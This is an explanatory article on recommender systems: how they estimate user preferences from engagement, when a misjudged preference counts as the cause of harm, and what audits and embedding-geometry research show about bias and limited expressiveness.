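# Harms from recommender systems that misjudge what their users want

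## How a recommender estimates preferences, and when a wrong estimate counts as the cause of harm

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a particular person, such as posts, videos, songs, products or medical treatments. Unlike a search engine, it usually works without a query. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) gives news as a clear example of why this is useful, since people cannot search for an event they have not heard of. Amazon launched the first widely known recommender system in the late 1990s, Netflix followed in 2000, and the social media companies mostly built theirs in the 2010s.

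A recommender chooses items for a person by estimating how much they want each one. Its preference model makes these estimates, mostly from engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies and viewing time. People attribute several harms to bad estimates, including a distorted picture of political opponents, lowered self-esteem and unsafe medical recommendations. Each of these claims needs an argument, because misjudging what someone wants doesn't always harm them, and a recommender can also cause harm when its estimates are accurate.

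### From candidate items to a ranked feed

Large platforms build their recommenders in much the same way. Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes the shared design in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). X, formerly Twitter, has published enough of its system to serve as the example here.

No platform can score every post for every visitor while a page loads, so a recommender first uses a fast, rough procedure to select a few hundred candidates. According to its documentation, X's "For You" feed draws these mainly from recent posts by accounts the user follows and from posts by everyone else (X, 2026). For the second group, one neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, another does the same for each post, and the system retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters then remove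 duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts by blocked or muted authors.

For each surviving post, a larger model predicts what the user would do on seeing it. X's model outputs fifteen probabilities. Some are for positive actions such as a like, a reply or a repost, one is for dwelling (pausing on the post), and four are for complaints ("not interested", mute, block and report). Narayanan explains that such predictions are based on what people with similar histories did when they saw similar posts. Each user can supply a lot of this data. He calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of more than half a million videos watched or skipped.

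The recommender then combines the predictions into one number by multiplying each probability by a weight and adding up the results:

score = (weight of action 1 × probability of action 1) + (weight of action 2 × probability of action 2) + …

Complaints carry negative weights. The table below illustrates the weighting with made-up numbers. A like has a weight of 1, hiding the post has a weight of −20, and a reply is shown with two different weights.

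| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Chance of hiding it | Score if a reply weighs 10 | Score if a reply weighs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's holiday photograph | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Angry post about a politician | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

The angry post ranks higher with the heavier reply weight, and the photograph ranks higher with the lighter one, although the user and the predictions are the same in both cases. The weights are therefore as much a part of the preference model as the predictions are. They turn predictions of behaviour into an estimate of what the user wants, and that estimate can be wrong even when every prediction is right.

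Companies have changed these weights substantially. According to Narayanan, the formula that Facebook introduced in 2018 counted a reshare 30 times as much as a like. The company found in 2019 that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and in 2020 it cut the reshare weight to 1.5. Comments kept a high weight, which he thinks probably favoured divisive posts again. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a study that reconstructs X's ranking, reports that X kept the additive formula in its January 2026 release and cut the weight of a reply from 13.5 to 5.0 in the weights it published in August.

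The platform adjusts the scores (X lowers them for posts by an author who appears repeatedly), then sorts by score to produce the feed. It records what the user does with the feed and trains the next version of the model on that record.

That last stage creates a loop. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, in *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (2022), point out that the resulting data are not a fair sample of anyone's tastes, because the recommender chose most of what the user had a chance to respond to. A missing click may mean that the user disliked the item, or that it never appeared or was too far down for the user to notice.

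### Revealed, stated and reflective preference

Suppose a man using a video app in bed watches eleven clips of street fights to the end and skips a documentary about glaciers. His revealed preference, which is inferred from what he does, is for fights. His stated preference, which he reports when the app asks what he would like to see more of, is for documentaries. His reflective preference is what he would want after thinking it over with the relevant facts. If he looked over a month of his viewing and the sleep he lost to it, he would drop the fights, admit that he will never want a glacier documentary at midnight, and settle for twenty minutes of stand-up comedy.

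Viewing records and surveys can both miss what a user wants. Behaviour misleads partly because much of it is automatic, and some models treat this as a conflict between an impulsive self and a deliberate self in the same person. Behaviour can also mislead because people choose things before they know what they are like. Adomavicius and colleagues note how many one-star and two-star reviews on Amazon come from confirmed buyers, who revealed a preference by paying for a product before they found out what it was like.

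Asking users to rate items is also an unreliable way to learn their tastes, because their ratings partly reflect what the system predicted. In experiments that Adomavicius and colleagues review, researchers secretly raised or lowered the predicted rating for a film, song, television programme or joke before showing participants the prediction. A shift of one star in the prediction moved participants' own ratings by about 0.35 stars on a five-star scale, even when they had only just watched or heard the item. For songs, one extra star in the prediction raised the price participants offered to pay by almost 20 per cent.

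Reflective preference is harder to observe than either. The closest practical proposal, from *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021), is to show users a summary of the past month's recommendations and usage, give them time to think, and then ask how well it matches their goals. Users would answer with more information than in an ordinary survey, but the method still has a survey's weaknesses.

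### What makes a preference model inaccurate

A preference model is inaccurate when it ranks items differently from how the person would rank them on reflection. Only the order matters, so a model that ranks items correctly is accurate even if it overestimates every score by half. A model that correctly predicts a person will watch eleven videos of street fights is still inaccurate if it ranks those videos higher than the person would on reflection. Hardly any model will match a person's considered ranking exactly, so it is easy to show that a recommender is inaccurate. This establishes little about harm without knowing which items are misranked and why.

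A recommender can misjudge what users want by learning from the wrong signal. Until 2012 YouTube ranked videos by how often people clicked on them, and uploaders responded with sexualised thumbnails. The company then switched to expected watch time. Yahoo and Facebook made a similar change, using the time a reader stays on a page before coming back. Stray and colleagues warn that optimising for time spent in an app may reduce clickbait but increase addiction.

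A pause while scrolling, or dwelling, is even weaker evidence of what a user wants. The formula Twitter published in 2023 appeared to leave out dwelling. Narayanan welcomed this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, because people stare at many things they would never choose to promote. X now lists dwelling among the actions it predicts, but its documentation does not give the weight.

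A model may instead be unable to represent a preference because its expressiveness (the range of preferences it can represent) is too narrow. X's ranking model scores each candidate post independently, which keeps scores consistent and lets the system store them. But a user might want to see one post about a war this morning and then no more. Separate scores cannot represent this preference, however much data the company collects, because it concerns the mix of posts. The designers therefore have to add corrections after scoring, such as the penalty for repeated authors.

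Preferences also change. Someone who spends six weeks watching videos about job interviews stops wanting them after getting an offer, but their viewing history still includes those six weeks. The recommender may cause some of this change. Platforms deliberately show users unfamiliar material to find out whether they like it, and users may come to like it through exposure. It is then unclear whether the model should match the preferences users had before the recommendations or the ones they have afterward.

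### Faults that resemble a wrong estimate

Several other failures can fill a feed with the same bad items, and a better preference model would cure none of them.

A company may know what its users want and pursue revenue instead. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that platforms tune feeds to session length, engagement and return visits because these measure the attention platforms can sell to advertisers. If a company would keep its feed the same even with a perfect estimate of every user's reflective preferences, the fault lies in the feed's objective rather than in an honest mistake about what users want.

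Real cases are harder to classify. Narayanan recounts that in early 2021, Facebook used surveys to train a model that flagged posts as "bad for the world". The first version suppressed objectionable posts, but people opened the app less often, and the company deployed a weaker version. The company seems to have knowingly made a commercial choice. The evidence doesn't quite prove this, because readers can want posts that are bad for the world, and people might have opened the app less often because they were disappointed.

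False content is a separate fault from a wrong preference estimate, but the two can overlap. Suppose a reader wants news about a vaccine and the recommender shows an invented story about one. The topic is right, but the story is false. Whether the recommender also misjudged the reader's preferences depends on whether the reader would still want the story after learning it was false. Most people presumably would not, so ranking it highly for them was also a preference error. Some would still want it, and for them the preference estimate was correct.

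A recommender can make a bad recommendation even when it estimates a user's preferences correctly. If almost nobody makes astronomy videos in a viewer's language, the recommender may fill the gap with astrology, and a better estimate of her taste would not help. But if the videos exist and the candidate stage failed to retrieve them because it inferred the wrong interests from her history, the preference model is at fault. In medicine, a system may correctly estimate that a patient prefers tablets to injections, but wrongly treat a tablet as safe for her when it is dangerous with her kidney disease.

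### A four-step test

An inaccurate preference model counts as the cause of a harm when four things hold:

1. The model was wrong about what the person wanted.
2. The error changed what the recommender showed.
3. What the recommender showed caused harm.
4. An accurate model would have shown something less harmful.

An error in estimating preferences must have changed the feed to count as the cause of harm. This rules out errors that filters or later adjustments cancelled, and errors far down a list that nobody scrolls through. The harm must also be one that an accurate model would have avoided, which rules out most of the other faults that can look like wrong estimates. If every available item is bad, or if the person wants the harmful item on reflection, correcting the estimate would not prevent the harm.

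*Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (Kovacs, Kazemian and colleagues, 2025) mentions that YouTube repeatedly showed fertility advertisements to infertile women who had tried to opt out. Their attempts to opt out are unusually direct evidence of what they wanted. It is easy to believe that the advertisements distressed them, and a system that respected the request would have shown something else. It is less clear that a wrong estimate of their preferences caused the advertisements to appear. An advertiser's bid could have placed them whatever the model estimated, in which case the fault would lie in how the advertising was sold.

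Recommender systems often misjudge what users want, usually without harming them. According to Narayanan's figures, users on most platforms engage with fewer than 1 per cent of the items recommended to them, and even on TikTok the rate is only a little over 5 per cent. Many of the ignored items must have been poor guesses, but users only had to scroll past them.

His example of harm without error is a user who consumes election misinformation and may love it. If this user would still want it after hearing the corrections, because it rallies his side, then the model has estimated his preferences correctly, and the harm falls on other people and on the election. Stray and colleagues raise the harder question of whether a platform should thwart a user's expressed wish for dieting videos if it can infer that she has an eating disorder. Showing her the videos fits her revealed and stated preferences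 but may well go against her reflective preference. Whether the model is wrong about her therefore depends on a preference that nobody has measured.

Getting evidence for all four steps is difficult even with a company's cooperation. Published code is of limited help because a recommender's behaviour depends on trained models and user data that companies keep private. Twitter's 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, but Narayanan explains that nobody outside the company could calculate from this how much audience those posts gained. Platforms rely on A/B tests, which change the feed for a random group of users and compare them with the rest. These tests measure short-term effects on individuals well but are usually too brief to detect slow ones. Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. A/B tests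 also miss harm to a whole society, because it affects the comparison group too.

### How often recommenders show harmful items

The broadest count is *8%–10% of algorithmic recommendations are 'bad', but…* (Hilbert, Thakur and colleagues, 2023), which pools 151 audits from 33 studies of YouTube, search engines, Twitter, Facebook, TikTok and others. "Bad" here means potentially harmful content, such as misinformation, extremism, discrimination or material unsafe for children, and explicitly does not mean a recommendation that the user dislikes. On average, 10.1 per cent of the recommendations in an audit were bad, or 8.9 per cent without three extreme cases, and the median was 5.9 per cent. A smaller group of audits also counted "good" recommendations, which protect users, for example by answering a vaccine question correctly. These made up about 24 per cent of recommendations in that group.

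After the team excluded four audits from one children's channel study, starting from bad material led to more bad material 10.5 per cent of the time, while starting from good material led to bad material 3.3 per cent of the time. Good material led to more good material 37.5 per cent of the time.

These rates are probably too high, as Hilbert and colleagues acknowledge, because auditors deliberately look for bad items. Some searched for "flat earth", for example. The team does not claim that the bad items harmed anyone. The rates also don't measure how often recommenders misjudge preferences, because many audits use fake profiles that researchers set up to watch what a platform recommends, and a fake profile has no reflective preference for the recommender to get wrong.

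## When behaviour is a poor guide to what people want

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that a platform whose only aim is to make its users happy can still harm them if it treats what they do as a record of what they want. Companies that sell attention to advertisers also have a financial reason to show people things they will regret watching, but if the paper is right, removing that motive would not remove the harm.

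"The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want" compares the platform to the host of a party. A guest has eaten nearly all the crisps in a bowl, and the host wonders whether to refill it. The guest may love crisps, or he may be hoping that the host will move the bowl out of his reach. If so, a kind host who goes by what the guest ate will make things worse by bringing more. Had the bowl held salad, refilling it would probably have been fine. A platform that ranks posts by predicted engagement makes the same inference as the host, that people want more of whatever they consume.

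### The two-self model

Kleinberg and colleagues turn the story into a small mathematical model. They split the user into an impulsive self, which reacts to the item on the screen, and a reflective self, which looks ahead and compares the session with other ways to spend the time. They treat the reflective self's wishes as the person's actual preferences. Four quantities determine what happens:

- **v** is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
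- **W** is the value of whatever the user would otherwise do in the time one item takes, such as sleeping.
- **q** is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- **p** is the probability that an item triggers an impulse to go on to the next one, whatever the reflective self wants. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A session has up to two phases. In the first, the reflective self is still interested. It has a chance of 1 − q of losing interest after each item, so this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each brings a net gain of v − W. In the second phase the reflective self wants to leave, but it can only do so when an item fails to trigger the impulse. This phase lasts p/(1 − p) items on average. Each of these items costs the user W, because she gets nothing from it and loses the time. Adding the two phases gives:

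expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Utility here means the benefit of a visit compared with not visiting. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app. It takes its own future weakness into account and stays away if the expected utility is negative.

Suppose that v is 2 and W is 1. The table shows what happens when the platform changes its content in different ways.

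| Content | q | p | Average session length | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 items | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 items | 10 |
| Somewhat moreish | 0.8 | 1/2 | 6 items | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 items | 0 |

Raising q to 0.9 doubles both the length of the session and the benefit to the user, while raising p to 5/6 doubles the length but eliminates the benefit. A platform that sees only session length would count these changes as equal successes. If it raised p any further, the user would quit, and her average session would drop from ten items to none, although the company's figures would have shown only improvement until then. Kleinberg and colleagues think this may be why people who announce that they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

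Moreishness isn't always bad, because content that is hard to put down is often more enjoyable. Suppose v rises with p, so that v = 2 + 0.8p. Utility then climbs from 5 to a peak of 6 at p = 0.5, and sessions lengthen from five items to six. Engagement is a good guide up to that point, but beyond it sessions keep lengthening while utility falls. When p reaches about 0.9, sessions average nearly 14 items and are worth nothing to the user. The platform would need to know which side of the peak it was on, which it can't determine from session length.

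The model shows that harm of this kind is possible, but doesn't measure how common it is. It assumes that every item comes from the same random distribution and that the platform uses only session length, whereas real platforms also record complaints and return visits. The harm is also limited because the reflective self decides whether to open the app. The user therefore never does worse on average than if she had stayed away, though she misses out on the better feed she could have had. This is no longer guaranteed if she misjudges herself. In the original example, a user who believes her p is 0.5 when it is really 0.9 expects to gain 4 from each visit but loses 4 on average.

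### Quick choices in the laboratory

In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested whether people choose differently on impulse. They studied a preference that many people would disown, favouring members of their own group, and predicted that a recommender would learn more of this bias from quick, automatic choices than from slow ones.

Researchers asked 981 Americans to pick four films from a list of 42. Each film came with a real review and the name of a supposed recommender, such as "Amanda A.", that suggested a race and a gender. The researchers assigned the names at random, so a preference for films recommended by people of one's own race or gender could not be due to the films themselves. Some participants had 15 minutes and were told that this was plenty. The others had five minutes, a warning that this was not much, and a clock counting down in milliseconds.

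Participants with plenty of time were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the person recommending it belonged to their own group, against a base rate of 17.8 per cent for the other films. That is weak evidence of bias. Among rushed participants the difference was 3.1 points, which is very unlikely to be chance. The team then trained one recommender system on the rushed choices and another on the unhurried ones, and used both to rank films for the same set of other participants. The system trained on rushed choices placed own-group recommendations 2.7 positions above the rest, while the one trained on unhurried choices placed them about one position above.

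A second experiment, with 753 white men, complicates this result. Rushing did not make them more biased. Their preference for their own group was 0.8 points without time pressure and 0.5 with it, and neither was distinguishable from zero. The recommender based on rushed data still had a larger gap (3.3 positions) than the one based on unhurried data (1.9).

Agan and colleagues explain that a recommender predicts from averages over similar people and films, which removes much of the noise in individual choices. Sorting by those predictions can then turn a tiny difference in probability into a difference of several positions in the ranking. This explains well how a recommender can magnify a slight bias, but not why the rushed data should produce more bias when the rushed men showed no more of it. A recommender can also magnify a chance pattern in its training data just as easily. The evidence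 that haste itself adds bias therefore comes mostly from the first experiment. Agan (2025), in a trial registration also called *Automating Automaticity*, planned a larger test with 1,600 white men. The registration dates from just before the planned start in July 2025 and contains no results.

A third experiment tested how a biased ranking affects later choices. Its 757 participants were all white men. The 389 who saw films in random order had an own-group preference of 0.9 points, again indistinguishable from zero. The other 368 saw films in an order set by a recommender trained on the earlier rushed choices, and their preference was 3.6 points. That recommender had moved own-group recommendations up by 8.3 positions, about as far as it moved films in a participant's favourite genre. The instructions also told this group that the order reflected what they would like most, which may have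 added to the effect. A platform that trained its next model on these choices would find more apparent evidence of a bias that its own ranking had helped to produce.

### The Facebook audits

Agan and colleagues then looked for the same pattern on Facebook by comparing two of its systems. News Feed ranks friends' posts, which people scroll through and react to quickly. People You May Know suggests new friends, and people decide more slowly whether to add them. In a survey, 300 users reported deliberating more over friend suggestions than over posts, by 0.22 standard deviations on a combined index. If automatic behaviour causes the bias, News Feed should be more biased than People You May Know.

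In a 2020 audit, 662 American users shared their screens with a research assistant on a video call. Among the first 60 posts in their feeds, they rated each one that came from a person on a scale from 1 ("can skip") to 7 ("definitely want to see"), while the assistant noted the poster's apparent race. Many of them also rated how familiar they found each person in 60 friend suggestions. The team repeated the audit in India, where it defined groups by religion, Hindu or Muslim, which the assistants could usually tell from names.

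The table shows the average advantage of own-group items over other items with the same rating. The standard error measures sampling uncertainty, and an estimate more than about twice its standard error is unlikely to be due to chance.

| System | Users | Items | Own-group advantage, in positions | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News Feed, US | 662 | 28,747 | 1.19 | 0.21 |
| Friend suggestions, US | 436 | 25,593 | −0.24 | 0.22 |
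| News Feed, India | 183 | 7,864 | 1.11 | 0.40 |
| Friend suggestions, India | 172 | 10,880 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

In both countries News Feed favoured posts from the user's own group, although users had rated own-group posts and other posts very similarly. Friend suggestions showed no detectable bias in either country. The News Feed advantage was about one position in 60, but the users' own ratings didn't have a much larger effect. In the American data, a post that the user rated one standard deviation higher appeared only 1.69 positions further up. Facebook had already selected these 60 posts from a larger pool, so the ratings may have mattered more at that earlier stage. Near the top of the feed, where bias would matter most, American users were 2.2 percentage points more likely to find an own-group post in their top ten than an equally rated post from outside their group. In India the difference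 was too small to detect.

The contrast between the two systems is weaker evidence about automatic behaviour than it looks. The systems differ in many other ways, as Agan and colleagues acknowledge. Users rated friend suggestions for familiarity, so the friend-suggestion half of the audit doesn't directly test whether the ranking departed from what they wanted. The American sample was young, about two-thirds female and about 40 per cent Asian. When the team reweighted it to match the national population, the estimated bias in friend suggestions rose to 0.35 positions, with a standard error of 0.45. That is still compatible with no bias, but also with one as large as News Feed's.

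Closeness might account for part of the News Feed result, because people probably react more to their close friends, who may more often share their race. In a subsample of 120 users, the bias persisted among posts from people outside the user's family, so family ties alone can't explain it, but close friendships might still contribute.

On the four-step test, the News Feed audit is fairly good evidence for the first two steps. The ranking departed in a consistent direction from what users said they wanted, shifting posts by about one position. The audit did not measure harm. Agan and colleagues cite research in which contact between groups reduces prejudice, and worry that a biased feed reduces contact even between people who have become friends across groups. This is plausible, but they did not test whether moving a friend's post down one place makes anyone more prejudiced. A later audit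 also compared ranking with stated preferences on Twitter, and it belongs with the evidence on politics.

### What platforms find when they ask

Companies can survey many more users than academics can. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (January 2026) describes a one-question survey shown in randomly selected viewing sessions. Users answer "To what extent does this video match your interests?" on a five-point scale. Meta compared the answers with its earlier "interest heuristics", or rules for inferring users' interests.

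The heuristics did badly. Of the videos they identified as matching a user's interests, users said only 48.3 per cent did. The heuristics identified 45.4 per cent of the videos that users said were a match, and classified 59.5 per cent of all videos correctly. These figures imply that about 39 per cent of the videos in the test were a match, so labelling every video "no match" would have been correct about 61 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the heuristics. The heuristics were still better at finding matches than random selection, which would have been right only about 39 per cent of the time. Meta's figures cover only these heuristics, and its post gives no equivalent for the full ranking model.

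Meta then trained a small model on the survey answers. Its inputs included the main ranking model's predictions of behaviour and some new features. Accuracy rose to 71.5 per cent, and 63.2 per cent of the videos it identified were a match. So engagement data seem to contain a good deal of information about what interests people when the company uses survey answers to interpret them, although more than a third of the identified videos still didn't match.

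When Meta tested the new model in ranking with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 per cent, low ratings fell by 6.84 per cent, and total engagement rose by 5.2 per cent. In the two-self model, this looks more like an increase in v or q than in p, and it suggests that a platform can sometimes please users and hold their attention at the same time. But a company has little reason to publicise a change that pleased users but led them to spend less time on its platform. Facebook's "bad for the world" model, which the company weakened after people opened the app less often, was closer to that kind of change.

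Another group at Meta found little connection between engagement and answers to a different survey question. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked users in 18 countries who had just seen a video how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. They collected 63,708 answers and calculated the mutual information between the answers and each engagement signal, which is zero when knowing one reveals nothing about the other. It was below 0.15 for every signal. They caution that some of the gap arises because surveys and behavioural records are different kinds of measurement. A low figure also can't show whether the survey answers or engagement are closer to what people want.

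### In defence of revealed preference

Someone who trusts behaviour can explain all these discrepancies by arguing that people answer surveys inaccurately. People can tell an app that they want documentaries without having to watch any, and most like to look better than they are. On this view, Facebook users do prefer posts from their own group but are reluctant to admit it.

Agan and colleagues reply that their participants did not know the study was about race. They asked 50 participants what they thought its purpose was, and none mentioned race. This is a reasonable answer, though people may want to appear fair-minded to a stranger on a video call whatever the study is about. Their other replies are weaker. They argue that to hide a bias, participants would have had to keep a running tally of their ratings for each group across 60 posts, but a participant could just add a point whenever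 a post came from another group. They also argue that misreporting should have affected friend suggestions, but participants rated those on familiarity, which few people would feel pressure to exaggerate.

The size of the News Feed bias is a better reason to doubt that misreporting explains all of it. Based on how strongly ratings were associated with posts' positions in the feed, participants would have had to overrate posts from other groups by more than a point on the seven-point scale. That would be a large error to attribute to politeness, although the figure would be smaller if the ratings were noisy for other reasons.

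Surveys have problems besides dishonesty. Only some people answer them, so companies have to correct for those who don't. The experiments on predicted ratings showed that displaying a prediction can shift what people report. Meta also asks its question while the user is still watching videos, when the man with eleven street-fight clips could truthfully reply that they match his interests a great deal. That would be a stated preference, but a hasty one, and it might be no closer to his reflective preference than his viewing history is.

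Bakhshi and colleagues also tested whether survey answers predict who comes back the next day. Their model was right 78 per cent of the time without survey data, and 83 per cent with the question about returning. Adding answers about whether the video was worth the user's time, or matched their interests, made no significant difference. Those answers may still measure something important about what users want, because coming back is itself behaviour, and people can return every day to an app they wish they used less. The result counts slightly against the two-self model. If opening the app is a reflective decision, then whether its videos are worth the time should help predict it, though an answer about one video may be too little information to do so.

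There is also a moral argument for going by behaviour, because the alternative lets someone else decide which of our choices are mistakes. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective self's preferences are the ones that count, and their formula gives no weight to the pleasure of acting on impulse. Many people would say that an evening of silly videos was a good evening. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms As a Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, argue that leaving people alone respects revealed preference but does little about their mistakes, while nudging them corrects mistakes but requires assumptions about what is good for everyone. They hope algorithms will help each person work out what they would choose after full consideration, which is close to what reflective preference means here.

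These are good reasons not to treat surveys as the truth about what people want, but they don't justify treating engagement that way either. However unreliable surveys are, the two users in the worked example get very different benefits from sessions of the same length.

Some behaviour is more deliberate than the rest, so the choice is not simply between behaviour and surveys. Agan and colleagues surveyed 576 adults about what they do on seven platforms, including Amazon, Netflix and TikTok, and found that people consider some actions much more carefully than others. Filing a complaint presumably takes more thought than letting a video play, and people don't do it to impress a researcher. So if ranking partly by survey answers reduces complaints, misreporting alone is unlikely to explain the survey results. *USM* (2024) describes such a test on a live platform. After the platform launched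 a ranking model based on survey answers, corrected for bias, reports fell by 1.75 per cent and dislikes by 2.57 per cent. Bakhshi and colleagues likewise found that users reported less content, and marked less of it "not interested", in a 14-day test of ranking by predicted intention to return. These improvements are small, but they are changes in behaviour, which is the evidence that defenders of revealed preference ask for.

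## What a preference model can and cannot represent

Survey answers may be better evidence than clicks, but they don't help if the preference model cannot represent what users say. A user might tell a music service that she loves metal and string quartets but dislikes orchestral metal. Some models cannot rank orchestral metal below the other two while also treating her as a fan of both. Asking her again won't change that, because the limit is in the model's mathematics.

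### Three meanings of "expressive"

The word "expressive" can refer to three different properties of a recommender.

**Predictive capacity** is how closely a model can fit recorded behaviour. For example, Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *PrefPalette*, built a model of Reddit users' preferences that draws on 19 attributes of a comment, such as humour, politeness and respect for tradition. They tested how often it could pick which of two comments had received more net votes (upvotes minus downvotes). Across 45 Reddit communities, it was on average 46.6 per cent more accurate than GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model from OpenAI. The test did not measure whether voters would, on reflection, want more of the comments they upvoted.

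**Expressiveness about preferences** is the range of preferences a model can represent, whatever data it receives. A model that stores one popularity score per item can represent only one ranking, so it cannot represent the tastes of two people with opposite preferences, even with perfect data about both.

**User control** is the range of things users can tell the system. If an app's only control is a like button, users can't ask for fewer violent videos after ten at night, even if the model could represent that wish. Stanford's *Whose?*, a textbook chapter on learning from human preferences, similarly distinguishes elicitation (how a system collects data and from whom) from learning (where designers decide what patterns of preference the model allows).

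From here on, "expressiveness" on its own means expressiveness about preferences. A model's expressiveness doesn't always rise with its predictive capacity. A huge neural network may predict the average user's clicks very well and still give every user the same ranking.

### One vector per user

Many recommenders, like X's candidate stage, represent each user and each item as a list of numbers, called a vector or an embedding. They score an item for a user by taking the dot product of the two vectors, multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. In the simplest version, matrix factorisation, training sets the numbers so that the dot products match known ratings as closely as possible.

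Companies like dot products because search software can quickly find the highest-scoring items in a large catalogue. Many neural recommenders use them too. Ohsaka and Togashi (2023) point out in *Curse of "Low" Dimensionality in Recommender Systems* that a network may compute the vectors in an elaborate way and still combine them with a dot product at the end. The limits of dot products then apply to that network as well.

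The music fan's case, with made-up numbers, shows one of these limits. Suppose the first entry in each vector measures how much an item resembles metal and the second how much it resembles chamber music. The fan likes both equally, so training places her vector halfway between them, at (0.71, 0.71).

| Item | Item's vector | Score with one user vector, (0.71, 0.71) | Score with two user vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), keeping the higher |
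|---|---|---|---|
| Metal album (liked) | (1, 0) | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| String quartet (liked) | (0, 1) | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| Orchestral metal (disliked) | (0.71, 0.71) | 1.0 | 0.71 |

With one vector, the system ranks the item she dislikes first. Moving her vector does not fix this. If it is (a, b), with both numbers positive, the blend scores 0.71 × (a + b), which is at least 1.4 times the smaller of a and b, so the blend beats at least one of the items she likes. Giving her two vectors, and scoring each item by whichever vector gives it the higher score, produces the right order.

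Guo, Krauth and colleagues (2021) study a related failure in *The Stereotyping Problem in Collaboratively Filtered Recommender Systems*. Collaborative filtering predicts a person's tastes from those of people with similar histories. If Alice and Bob both enjoy one item and Alice enjoys another, the system predicts that Bob will enjoy it too. Guo and colleagues observe that it predicts dislikes in the same way. When people who like one kind of item tend to dislike another, training places the two kinds' vectors far apart. No single user vector can then be close to both, so someone who likes both kinds will see only one of them.

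The team proves that this can happen even when every item could be somebody's top recommendation. It also proves that any combination of items can fill the list if the user has at least as many vectors as the list has places, and each item could rank first for some vector. The system can then give the user one vector for each wanted item, pointing in a direction where that item ranks first.

Guo and colleagues simulated 20,000 users and 500 items on five topics. One topic, the minority topic, was unlike the others, and a fifth of the users liked both it and a mainstream topic. The team trained an ordinary model, which represents each user with a single vector, on a sample of ratings and used it to choose two items for each user. Over 99 per cent of the items the model chose for these minority users came from the minority topic, whereas a system that followed their true preferences would have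 drawn only about 45 per cent from it. The model never offered them a pair from two different topics, although 30 per cent of their pairs should have been mixed.

The team designed these users to have two separate interests, so the simulation shows what a one-vector model does to such people but not how common they are. Guo and colleagues trained the same kind of model on nine million real ratings from MovieLens, a film recommendation site. Among the 400 most popular films, the top-two lists for nearly 70,000 users contained only 8.1 per cent of the possible pairs, and the most similar films appeared together almost 100 times as often as the least similar. This fits the theory, but many people do want two similar films, and nobody recorded which pairs these users wanted.

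The simulations also compared the one-vector model with an ideal recommender that used the true preferences, whereas a real multi-vector model would have to learn them from data. Guo and colleagues cite an earlier multi-interest system by Cen and colleagues (2020) that learned several vectors per user and captured users' interests better.

### Longer vectors

Designers can also keep one vector per user and make it longer. A third number could separate blends from pure styles, and the music fan's vector could then lower the scores of blends.

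Ohsaka and Togashi calculate how much difference length makes. If each vector is a single number, the model can produce only two rankings, the order of popularity and its reverse. With two numbers and four items, it can produce at most 12 of the 24 possible orders. In general, if there are n items and each vector has d numbers, the number of different top-K lists is at most

n^min(K, 2d)

so the limit grows exponentially with d until it reaches the number of lists that exist. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-based Link Prediction* (2025) makes the same point about models that predict links between entities: the shorter the vectors, the more orderings become impossible.

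This does not prove that the vectors in today's recommenders are too short. For a list of ten items, the formula no longer rules out any lists once vectors have five numbers, and Ohsaka and Togashi tested models whose vectors had between 8 and 4,096. The limit matters more for ranking a whole catalogue. Ohsaka and Togashi acknowledge that a model able to produce many different lists may still be unable to produce the ones people want.

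Their experiments are better evidence that vector length matters in practice. On data about films, songs and consumer reviews, models with short vectors recommended popular items far more heavily than models with longer ones. The geometry helps explain this. If a user's vector ranks a few hits above the obscure items, anything lying between those hits must also outrank the obscure items, much as orchestral metal rose because it lay between two things the user liked.

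Some models in these experiments predicted users' choices almost equally well but differed greatly in how much of the catalogue they recommended. A company that compared them on accuracy alone would have had no reason to choose the one with more varied recommendations. In another test, Ohsaka and Togashi simulated a platform that retrains its model on users' responses to its own recommendations. On the film data, models with vectors of 128 and 256 numbers did worse than a model with 64 in the first round and better afterwards. The smaller model's recommendations had produced data on a narrower set of items, which limited its later versions. Academic tests usually cover only the first round, so they would have favored the smaller model.

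Longer vectors don't automatically produce more varied recommendations, however. Guo and colleagues found that increasing the length, up to 128 numbers, reduced prediction error but did not increase the variety of pairs the model recommended. When they used a model with 64 numbers per vector and calculated a user vector for a given pair, they usually found one that would make the model recommend that pair. The model could therefore represent most of the pairs they tried, but ordinary training did not give users the vectors that would have produced them.

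Longer vectors can also make a recommender harder to steer, though they can bring more items within users' reach. In *Recommendations and User Agency*, Dean, Rich and Recht (2019) studied which items users could get recommended by changing their ratings. Some items can never come first for anyone, because their vectors lie inside the region enclosed by the other items' vectors, so another item always scores higher. On MovieLens, for users who had seen fewer than 100 films, the team could confirm that about 60 per cent of films could reach a recommendation list with 16 numbers per vector, and about 99 per cent with 256 or 512.

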